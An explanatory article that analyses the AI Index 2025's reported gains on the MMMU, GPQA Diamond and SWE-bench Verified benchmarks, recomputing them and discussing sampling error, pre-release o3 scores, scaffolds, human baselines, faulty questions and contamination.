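# The one-year jump in MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench scores reported by the AI Index 2025

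## What the AI Index reported and how the gains were calculated

The AI Index is a yearly report on the state of artificial intelligence from an independent initiative at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its chapters cover research, technical performance, the economy, education, policy and public opinion. The project grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and its ninth edition is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

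The AI Index's technical chapter relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that also requires a research community to have adopted the test as its shared means of comparison.

The AI Index tends to drop a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that top scores are so close to the highest attainable that the test no longer separates the best systems. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) listed fifteen tests it had retired and introduced a batch of new ones. It also reported that most benchmarks show large gains soon after their introduction and slower gains later. A large jump on a one-year-old test is therefore roughly what one would expect from the Index's own history.

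A year later, the technical chapter led with results on three of the new tests. MMMU consists of college-level questions with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search does not easily answer. SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix a reported problem in a real software project by changing the code. In April 2025, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported gains of 18.8 percentage points on MMMU and 48.9 on GPQA, and a rise on SWE-bench from 4.4% to 71.7%, a difference of 67.3 percentage points. The chapter's web page, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), presented these numbers under the heading "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever."

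### The three subtractions

Each gain is one published score minus another. The subsets matter, because none of the three figures covers a whole benchmark.

| Test and subset | Starting score | Top score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation set (900 questions) | 59.4%: Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 78.2%: OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 18.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 38.8%: OpenAI's GPT-4, November 2023 | 87.7%: OpenAI's o3, announced 20 December 2024 | 48.9 points |
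| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 4.4%: system not named, end of 2023 | 71.7%: OpenAI's o3, announced 20 December 2024 | 67.3 points |

MMMU has about 11,500 questions, GPQA has 448, and SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, which the Index describes as the hardest subset. SWE-bench Verified contains the tasks that human engineers judged clear and fairly tested.

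"Within a year" fits the dates of the scores better than the dates of the models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but its 38.8% score comes from the paper that introduced GPQA that November. The two models in the GPQA comparison are thus about 21 months apart.

Stanford HAI took the scores from leaderboards, public repositories, company papers, blog posts and product releases rather than running the tests itself, and assumed that the companies had reported them accurately. A footnote in the 2025 edition dates the collection to early January 2025, but a later page describes the scores as current to mid-February. Stanford HAI probably did most of the work in January and added to it later. The discrepancy doesn't affect the three gains, because all six scores used to calculate them were public by the end of December.

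Only one of the starting values, the MMMU score of 59.4% on the validation set, appears in Stanford HAI's 2024 edition. For SWE-bench, that edition gave 4.8%, which Anthropic's Claude 2 scored on the full dataset after receiving a list of the files that the human programmers had changed in their own fix. The 4.4% starting value comes from the Verified subset, so it is a better comparison for o3's 71.7%.

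The 2025 edition wrongly attributes the 38.8% score on GPQA Diamond to "last year's AI Index". The best GPQA score in the 2024 chart is 41.0%, for GPT-4 with web search on the larger main set. The 2025 edition is still right to compare Diamond scores with each other. Subtracting the 2024 edition's numbers instead, despite the change of subset, would give gains of 46.7 points for GPQA and 66.9 for SWE-bench, close to the reported gains.

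### Which test gained most

SWE-bench scores rose by far the most in percentage points, and MMMU scores by far the least. But larger point gains are possible on tests where scores start low. A system that scores 59.4% can gain at most 40.6 points, while one that scores 4.4% can gain up to 95.6.

Measuring the gains as the percentage of errors eliminated adjusts for the benchmarks' different starting scores. The error rate fell from 40.6% to 21.8% on MMMU, a cut of about 46%. It fell from 61.2% to 12.3% on GPQA Diamond, a cut of 80%, and from 95.6% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a cut of 70%. By this measure GPQA improved the most, and MMMU is not as far behind as it is in percentage points. Ratios of new to old scores favor benchmarks with low starting scores. The SWE-bench score rose by a factor of about 16, GPQA's by 2.3 and MMMU's by 1.3.

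The Index also compares AI scores with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The MMMU baseline is 82.6%, from what the Index calls medium-level human experts, and o1 closed 81% of the gap between Gemini Ultra's score and that baseline. The GPQA Diamond baseline is 81.2% in the chart and 81.3% in the text beside it, and o3 was the first system to pass it. The 2025 edition gives no human score for SWE-bench.

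SWE-bench improved the most in points and in ratios, but not in the share of errors removed. Which measure is best depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how much unaided work a coding system can take over may care about successes, while someone who has to check every answer will care more about the errors that remain.

### How much could be luck

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Suppose the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. A system that would get a share $p$ of the whole pool right will then score $p$ on the test, give or take a standard error of

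$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. For the three top scores this comes to 1.4 points on MMMU, 2.3 on GPQA Diamond and 2.0 on SWE-bench Verified. The usual 95% margins are about twice as wide: ±2.7, ±4.6 and ±3.9 points.

The starting scores also have sampling errors. If these are independent of the errors in the final scores, the standard errors of the gains are about 2.1 points for MMMU, 4.2 for GPQA and 2.2 for SWE-bench. MMMU's gain of 18.8 points is the smallest relative to its standard error, but it is still nearly nine standard errors from zero, so luck in the choice of questions cannot explain any of the three gains.

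Sampling error can easily explain a small lead between two models. In the SWE-bench chart in Stanford HAI's AI Index 2025, the two highest scores on the Verified benchmark after o3's are 64.6% and 62.8%. That gap of 1.8 points is nine tasks out of 500, and the standard error of the difference is about three points. In April 2025, the trade publication R&D World reported a commentator's view that o3, which scored 82.9% on MMMU, was "genuinely better" than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 81.7%. That gap of 1.2 points is eleven questions out of 900, and the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points.

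The formula usually overstates the error of the difference between two models' scores, because both models answer the same questions. The size of the correction depends on how many questions only one of them gets right, which the headline scores don't show. The formula can also understate the error on SWE-bench, where tasks come in clusters from the same software projects. If a system tends to do well or badly on a whole project, 500 tasks carry less information than 500 independent ones would.

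Reuel and colleagues recommend that designers build benchmarks on which a 1% improvement is reliably detectable. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. At o3's level of accuracy, it would need about 4,100 just to reduce the 95% margin of error on a single score to one percentage point.

### The o3 scores came before o3

Two of the three top scores belong to OpenAI's o3, which the public could not use when OpenAI presented it on 20 December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that only safety researchers could apply for access and that OpenAI had confirmed no release date. Both scores come from that presentation. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger who was taking live notes, copied the 87.7% on GPQA Diamond from a slide, and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* listed it together with the 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The Index mentioned the model's limited availability in a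 footnote, but not next to the headline gains.

The o3 model that OpenAI (2025) released on 16 April 2025 scored somewhat lower on both tests, with 83.3% on GPQA Diamond and 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the technology site Beebom. The Decoder, an AI news site, described o3 as "refined" since December, so the two sets of scores may well come from different versions of the model.

The table below shows the recomputed gains and, in brackets, the share of errors removed. The last row excludes o3 and uses o1 for GPQA and the best remaining entry in the Index's chart for SWE-bench.

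| Top score used | MMMU | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Index printed it | 18.8 (46%) | 48.9 (80%) | 67.3 (70%) |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | 23.5 (58%) | 44.5 (73%) | 64.7 (68%) |
| Without o3 | 18.8 (46%) | 38.5 (63%) | 60.2 (63%) |

Replacing the announced o3 with the released one lowers GPQA by 4.4 points and SWE-bench by 2.6. Neither drop is large relative to the sampling error, and neither changes the overall result much. The MMMU entry in that row rises because the Index had used o1 there. Using the released o3 also extends the period to sixteen months. Leaving o3 out has a larger effect, lowering GPQA by more than ten points and eliminating its lead over SWE-bench in errors removed. The claim that GPQA improved most by that measure therefore depends on a single model's result.

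The scores in the last row also depend on the source. The Index lists 77.3% for o1 on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's December slide listed 78.0%. The 64.6% on SWE-bench comes from a system that Weights & Biases built around o1 with its own scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and retry. Neowin reported that o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 in OpenAI's own results, which implies 48.9% for o1. The best SWE-bench score without o3 can therefore differ by almost 16 points depending on which o1 result is used.

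For the April release, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks because the other 23 would not run on its internal infrastructure. On the full set, o3 would have scored between 65.9%, if it had failed all 23, and 70.5%, if it had solved them all. December's 71.7% may also be based on 477 tasks, since 342 out of 477 gives 71.7% and no whole number out of 500 does. However, an average over several runs would explain the decimal equally well, so this is only a suspicion.

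Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the 2024 level on SWE-bench Verified at about 60%. The scores in that passage are percentages of a human baseline, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict 71.7%, but the difference makes it risky to combine numbers from different editions into one series.

### The caveats in the Index itself

The 2025 edition discusses weaknesses of benchmarks, including saturation and the field's habit of taking developers' own scores at face value, as the Index itself does. Companies sometimes prompt their models in non-standard ways, which makes comparisons unreliable. The report cites Google's launch of Gemini Ultra, when the company reported a score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, using a technique that other developers had not used. The MMMU gain is also measured from a Gemini Ultra score, 59.4%, which the 2024 edition marked as reported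 by the model's developers.

The AI Index reports that developers' MMLU scores have differed from those of academic testers by as much as five points. If both MMMU scores were off by that much, in the directions that most inflate the gain, the gain would shrink from 18.8 points to 8.8. The same errors would reduce the GPQA gain to 38.9 points and leave the SWE-bench gain well over 50. Ordinary reporting differences could therefore account for a large part of the gain only on MMMU.

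The Index also relies on *BetterBench* for evidence that many benchmarks are poorly built. Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. They scored 24 benchmarks, 16 for general-purpose models and 8 for other kinds of AI. At least two reviewers gave each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion and had to agree on the score. By the Index's count, 14 of the 24 did not report statistical significance and 17 lacked scripts for repeating the results.

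GPQA was among the 24 benchmarks and scored considerably higher than MMLU. MMMU and SWE-bench do not appear in the chart that the Index reproduces from the study. The ratings concern design, documentation and upkeep. A high rating is some reassurance that GPQA was built carefully, but it doesn't show that the answer key is right or that o3 had never seen the questions.

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score without raising its ability. The 2025 edition of the AI Index offers little evidence on this problem. It cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination in many models' results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but the study did not cover MMMU, GPQA or SWE-bench. The Index did not adjust any of the three gains for contamination.

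## MMMU and GPQA: two sets of expert exam questions

MMMU covers roughly what an undergraduate learns. GPQA has no pictures, and its questions are meant to be too hard for clever people from outside the field.

### How MMMU works

For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 50 university students to collect questions from textbooks, lecture materials and online sources, and to write new ones where necessary. The students gathered about 13,000 questions. The researchers removed duplicates and dropped roughly a tenth of the questions as too easy, leaving 11,550 in 30 subjects. The subjects fall into six groups: business, science, medicine, engineering, art, and the humanities together with social science. To limit contamination, the researchers advised the students to prefer questions whose answers were not right beside them, such as those with answers at the back of a textbook.

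One question shows a political cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. The options are Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers.

About 94% of MMMU questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer. A program searches each response for the chosen option or value and marks it right or wrong. If it finds no valid option, it picks one at random, so an unusable reply to a four-option question has a one-in-four chance of being marked right.

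The Index's MMMU scores come from the 900 validation questions rather than the 10,500 test questions. The designers intended the validation questions partly for tuning, and tuning a system on the questions used to score it can raise its score. In the MMMU paper's main table, seven models whose developers supplied both results did 4.3 to 6.4 points better on the validation set than on the test set. OpenAI's GPT-4V did only 1.1 points better. The Index's scores may be a few points too high, but because both come from the validation set, this advantage should largely cancel out in the 18.8-point gain.

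### Answering without the picture

The Grange question doesn't really need its cartoon. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave only the text to Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that cannot process images. Its response identified the Grange as a nineteenth-century farmers' organization and selected Western farmers. Another question asks for the stages of a viral infection as labeled in a figure. Llama's response noted that no image was visible but selected the standard sequence, which was correct.

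Models can answer many MMMU questions without seeing the images. In the original MMMU tests, a text-only GPT-4 scored 34.9% on the validation set, against 22.1% for random guessing. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported 42.9% for Google's Gemini Pro without images. *MMGist* (2026) reported a text-only accuracy of 51.2%, using five recent models, most of them the smaller versions in their families. Corrected for lucky guesses, that is still more than a third of the questions.

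MMMU scores can therefore rise through wider knowledge or better elimination of implausible options, without any improvement in reading images. Measuring how much of the 18.8-point rise came that way would require scores for both Gemini Ultra and o1 on the questions without their images.

MMMU-Pro attempts to remove these shortcuts. Its developers had four text-only models answer every MMMU question ten times each, and discarded a question if at least three of the models usually got it right. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions and raised the number of options from four to ten. Human reviewers then removed 70 questions that were incoherent or had no clear connection to their image. The developers also made a second version of each question as a screenshot or photo, so that a model has to read the text from the image. The MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ten-option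 version and the screenshot version.

Scores fell by 16.8 to 26.9 points compared with the MMMU validation set. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show where the losses came from:

| Version of the test | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1% |
| After removing text-only questions, usually four options | 64.7% |
| Same questions, usually ten options | 54.0% |
| Ten options, question in a screenshot or photo | 49.7% |

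The extra options lowered scores the most, but much of that drop occurs because a guess is less likely to be right with ten options. After correcting both scores for chance, the fall from 64.7% to 54.0% becomes one from about 53% to 47%. The filter also removes easy questions, not just those that leak their answers. So the drop of about 17 points for GPT-4o doesn't mean that 17 points of its MMMU score were spurious. Going from four options to ten moved no model by more than two places in the ranking, which suggests that MMMU is better at comparing models than at measuring how much any of them understands.

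### How GPQA works

GPQA is a smaller and more selective test. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses it as test material, experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 minutes per question on average but scored only 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

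The *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, includes some of the worked examples the company gives models before the test. In one, a chemist leaves a synthesis lab and complains that the compounds are "on top of each other." The right answer is that they have similar polarities. Chemists often separate compounds by chromatography, in which substances of similar polarity travel about the same distance. Someone without lab experience could easily choose the option that the compounds are bonding to each other.

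The 198-question Diamond subset is usually described as the questions that both experts, and at most one of three non-experts, answered correctly. This rule is meant to keep difficult questions that have a clear answer.

Because every question has four options, raw scores overstate what a system knows. Suppose it knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so

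$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4's GPQA score from 38.8% to about 18% and o3's from 87.7% to about 84%, so the gain grows from 48.9 points to 65. On MMMU, where guessing scores 22.1%, the same correction lowers 59.4% and 78.2% to about 48% and 72%, a gain of 24 points. The formula is crude, because a system that can rule out two options has better odds than a blind guesser, but it shows how little GPT-4 could do on GPQA in 2023.

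### How much came from longer reasoning

Unlike earlier models, OpenAI's o1 and o3 produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. Stanford HAI calls this approach test-time compute because it uses more computation when the model answers rather than when the developer trains it. The GPQA Diamond scores below come from Vals AI, except GPT-4's, which is the Index's starting value.

| Model | Score | Corrected for guessing |
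|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.8% | 18% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 50.3% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.3% | 46% |
| o1 | 73.2% | 64% |
| o3, as released | 84.1% | 79% |

Models without long reasoning had gained about 20 points on GPQA by the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o1 and o3 models added the remaining 28 points, or 58% of the whole rise, to reach the 87.7% that OpenAI announced for o3. Their share is 69% if one compares only OpenAI's models and measures the gain from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 53.8%. On MMMU, the share from reasoning models is closer to half, since GPT-4o had already reached 69.1% before o1 scored 78.2%.

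These shares are an upper estimate of what reasoning contributed, because o1 and o3 may also have been better models in other ways. Comparing the same model with its long reasoning switched on and off is a cleaner test. Vals AI's table contains ten such pairs, all newer than o1. Reasoning raised the score in nine of them, and the median change across the ten was 6.3 points. Six of the pairs are below. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.

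| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens per question, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% | 2,880 and 6,770 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 47.7% | 62.4% | 2,170 and 5,890 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | 1,760 and 13,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 1,960 and 10,490 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | 2,490 and 9,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% | 6,370 and 6,290 |

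The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about as many tokens in both modes, so switching modes may have made little difference to how long it reasoned. Vals AI also prompts every model to work step by step, so none of these runs is entirely free of reasoning, and the pairs compare short reasoning with long.

Long reasoning clearly helps on GPQA, but it typically adds six points, much less than the 19-point gap between the later version of GPT-4o and o1. Some of that gap probably came from training. A model trained to reason well may also do better when it answers briefly, and comparing its scores with long reasoning on and off misses that benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 with long reasoning switched off still scored six points higher than o1 did with it on.

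MMMU seems to depend less on long reasoning. In scores that Stanford HAI published in 2026, extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's result by only 1.9 points, which is within sampling error. The MMMU researchers examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes and attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. More thinking time can't supply a fact the model never learned, and may not help it read a diagram correctly. The benefit of reasoning also varies by subject. On MMMU-Pro, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score by 14.5 points in technology and engineering but by only 1.6 in art and design.

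The extra reasoning was expensive. The AI Index 2025 reported that o1 was nearly six times as expensive as GPT-4o and 30 times slower. Vals AI's list prices per token also differ by a factor of six, but o1 used almost three times as many tokens per GPQA question, so each answer cost about 17 times as much. The difference in speed was smaller on GPQA, where o1 took 40 seconds per question and GPT-4o took 15. By September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 94.4% with output tokens that cost a sixteenth as much as o1's.

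### Who the human experts were

The 2026 edition of the AI Index raised the human baseline in its MMMU chart from 82.6%, the result for "medium" human experts, to 88.6%, the result for the "best" ones. Both numbers come from a test in which Yue and colleagues had 90 college seniors, three for each subject, answer the 30 validation questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The worst result was 76.2%.

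No student took the whole test, so 88.6% must be a composite, presumably of the top scorer in each subject. In that case luck could explain most of the spread. If three equally good students would each get 82.6% right in the long run, the standard error on 30 questions is 6.9 points. The best of the three would then average about 88.5% and the worst about 76.7%, almost exactly the published figures. Luck would matter somewhat less if some questions are harder than others, which this calculation ignores. Still, the "best expert" line probably doesn't represent a more expert group of people, and 82.6% is the better estimate of how a good senior does.

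Whether AI has passed people depends on which human score is used. OpenAI's own figure for o3, 82.9%, was marginally above the lower human score of 82.6% in April 2025. The 2026 edition uses scores from Vals AI, which gave o3 only 80.4%. By Vals AI's scores, the first model to pass 82.6% was GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. AI was still below the higher human score of 88.6% in February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2%, but that gap is three or four questions out of 900, well within sampling error.

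GPQA Diamond's expert score of about 81% is inconsistent with the rule for selecting its questions. If a question enters the subset only when both experts answer it correctly, their score on the subset should be 100%. An average of 81% means that one of the two was wrong on about 74 of the 198 questions, assuming that at least one was always right, so the rule must have had exceptions. Perhaps the designers kept some questions that an expert had missed but accepted after seeing the official answer.

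Whatever the exact rule, the questions behind the experts' score in the Index were selected partly using the experts' own answers. This raises their score, because some of their correct answers were lucky and the selection keeps those. A new group of experts would probably score below 81% on the same questions. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, another testing company, gives 65% for experts, but that is the result for all 448 questions. Measured against 65%, o1 had already passed the experts before OpenAI announced o3.

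A blind test of new experts would give a fairer baseline. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 experts, 17 of whom had completed a relevant PhD, to review the Diamond questions. But they saw the worked solutions, so the exercise checked the answer key and didn't measure how well experts do unaided.

### Scores since 2024

GPQA Diamond scores have kept rising, and the test is now close to useless for ranking the best models. The 2026 edition of the Index gives a score of 93% for 2025. When Vals AI last updated its table, on 1 September 2026, the top score was 95.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis has since listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which means it got about seven questions wrong.

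The Index's latest MMMU figure is the 88.2% from February 2026. Artificial Analysis includes MMMU-Pro in its evaluations but not the original MMMU.

### Faulty questions

GPT-6 Astra may have little room left to improve on GPQA. Recchia and colleagues marked seven of the 198 Diamond questions as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers. If the official answers to all seven are wrong, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven questions, which could be the same ones, but the overall score doesn't show which questions it missed.

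*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistics to look for bad questions. Normally, stronger models are more likely to choose the official answer. The audit flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered because they broke this pattern. Weaker models answered them almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same "wrong" option. That could mean the answer key has an error, or that the question has a very tempting wrong answer, which is what GPQA's writers were aiming for.

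There is less evidence on MMMU. The researchers examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes and found that three (2%) were errors in the test's annotations. GPT-4V got a little under half of all questions wrong, so this suggests that roughly 1% of MMMU questions have a wrong answer in the key. The method misses any question where the model agreed with a wrong key, and three cases are very few to generalize from.

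Faulty questions can't account for either of the gains the Index reports. Seven faulty questions could change a GPQA Diamond score by at most 3.5 points, and they are more likely to lower a strong model's score than to raise it.

### Contamination

Contamination is harder to rule out. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* found that Sphinx-X-MoE, a model that handles both text and images, scored 43.6% on MMMU without seeing any images, far above its underlying language model's score. The paper attributes this to MMMU questions leaking into the training data, though practice on similar exam questions could also have raised the score. The finding is not direct evidence about Gemini Ultra or o1.

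For GPQA, the research group Epoch AI compared published Diamond scores with its own runs for eight leading models, one per developer. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the published scores were on average less than a point higher. Vals AI's score of 84.1% for the released o3 is also close to OpenAI's 83.3%. Developers have evidently not fabricated their GPQA results. But these checks cannot detect contamination, because a model that had memorized the answers would repeat them for an outside tester too.

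The six questions from the statistical audit are weak evidence against memorization. A model repeating a memorized answer key would give the official answer even where it is wrong or unlikely, but the stronger models mostly chose other answers on these questions. This small sample doesn't show how much contamination contributed to the 48.9-point gain.

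## SWE-bench: repairing real software

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a SWE-bench task has many possible right answers, so automated tests decide whether a system's change to the code works.

### One task, from issue to verdict

One simple task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code, that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report, called an "issue" on GitHub, included the lines that triggered the crash. The system receives the issue and SymPy's code as it stood before the repair, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

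SymPy's developers had already fixed the fault through a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging. The pull request supplies the gold patch, which is the original human fix, and a test that `kernS` handles the expression correctly. The system sees neither. The benchmark's software applies the system's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second passed both times and catches damage to the rest of the program. The system gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this task as a good one because the hidden test checks exactly what the issue describes.

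A model with tools works through a task in steps. Anthropic published a typical run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model looked through the project's files, wrote a script that reproduced the fault, edited the source and ran the script again. It submitted its patch after 12 steps and passed. Other runs took more than 100 steps. Models often submit patches that pass the checks they ran themselves but fail the hidden tests.

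### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the code and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The average codebase has about 438,000 lines, and the average reference fix changes 33 of them.

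Many of the tasks were unfair because developers had written the tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions. One task requires a warning to use the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the system can't see.

OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task for vague issues and unfair tests, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% and vague issues in 38.3%, and some had both. From the about 540 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

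The resulting test, SWE-bench Verified, is fairer but narrow. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the test, and nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

Models also score higher on Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the full set. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, but OpenAI found that scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect when impossible tasks are removed.

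### Which system scored 4.4%

The Index's starting score belongs to Anthropic's Claude 2. *UTBoost* (2025), a paper about strengthening the benchmark's tests, includes the December 2024 Verified leaderboard, which lists Claude 2 with retrieved files at 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 tasks. Verified did not exist until August 2024, so this "end of 2023" score must be a later calculation. On the full set, Claude 2 had solved 1.96%, or about 45 tasks.

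In this primitive setup, a keyword search selected files that resembled the issue, and Claude 2 had to write a patch from them without running any code or opening another file. With the search settings that gave Claude 2 its best result, only 35% of searches found at least one of the files that needed changing. More than half of Claude 2's patches were too malformed to apply. Poor searches were only part of the problem, since Claude 2 scored just 4.8%, the figure in the Index's 2024 edition, even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files.

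The o3 model was tested with more support. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the tested version as an early checkpoint that had five tries to produce a candidate patch. These were probably retries after unusable output, not five chances to pass the hidden tests. The model almost certainly ran inside a scaffold, since OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o on Verified with several scaffolds.

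### Scaffolds or better models

Some models appear on the December 2024 leaderboard with more than one scaffold, which allows a rough split of the 67.3-point gain between models and scaffolds. The SWE-agent scaffold lets a model search and edit files with special tools, while Agentless has it follow a fixed procedure. The table shows two routes from a 2023 model to o3.

| System | Score | Main change from the row above |
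|---|---|---|
| **Route through OpenAI models** | | |
| GPT-4, retrieved files | 2.8% | |
| GPT-4, SWE-agent | 22.4% | Scaffold: +19.6 |
| GPT-4o, SWE-agent | 23.2% | Model: +0.8 |
| GPT-4o, Agentless | 38.8% | Scaffold: +15.6 |
| o3 | 71.7% | Model: +32.9 |
| **Route through Anthropic models** | | |
| Claude 2, retrieved files | 4.4% | |
| Claude 3 Opus, retrieved files | 7.0% | Model: +2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SWE-agent | 18.2% | Scaffold: +11.2 |
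| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's scaffold | 49.0% | Model: +30.8 |
| o3 | 71.7% | Model: +22.7 |

Scaffolds account for 51% of the gain on the first route and 17% on the second. Both shares could be too low, because the large final steps may partly reflect better scaffolds. But Anthropic built its scaffold on SWE-agent and kept it simple, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files, so most of the jump to Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came from the model.

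The split also depends on the order of the steps, because a scaffold only helps a model that can operate it. A strong model may hardly need one. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, put the code directly into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and got 38% on Verified without any tools, about what GPT-4o scored with Agentless. Claude 2 could not have used this method, because its prompt limit was far too small for most of the codebases.

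Elaborate scaffolds seem to matter less now. Most results on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page use mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with it and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Cohere's Command A scored 7.8% with mini-SWE-agent, so the score differences on that page come mostly from the models.

### Two versions of "near 100%"

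The AI Index's 2026 edition reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, measured relative to human performance, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* repeated both numbers without mentioning the scale, which makes it sound as if AI had solved nearly every task. The highest score in the Index's chart of actual scores is 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent in February 2026.

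Stanford HAI's figure of 60% of the human baseline can't be based on o3's score of 71.7%, because dividing by a baseline of 100% or less never lowers a score. OpenAI put the best published result in February 2026 at 80.9%. If that is nearly 100% of the baseline, the baseline is a little over 80%, and 60% of it is about 49%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored roughly that in late 2024, so the Index may have left o3 out.

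Actual scores approached 100% a few months later. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had recorded 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, and seven models from five companies had reached at least 95%. Vals AI has since retired the test because it was saturated, as it did with GPQA Diamond.

### Flawed tasks and memorized patches

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination.

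To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Most of these had tests that required details of the code that the issue did not specify, while others had tests that checked for features the issue did not describe.

One flawed task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue describing the task doesn't mention that name. A correct solution that uses another name fails because the tests can't import `get_annotation`.

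OpenAI examined only tasks that had given o3 trouble, so 59.4% is not the error rate for Verified as a whole. The 82 tasks it found flawed are 16.4% of the 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% estimated by Brand and Denain, who had judged 14 of 40 particularly difficult tasks invalid.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the gold patch and up to 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much new information each response contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models being questioned reproduced gold patches or task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for one Django task when given only its ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unclear how common this was.

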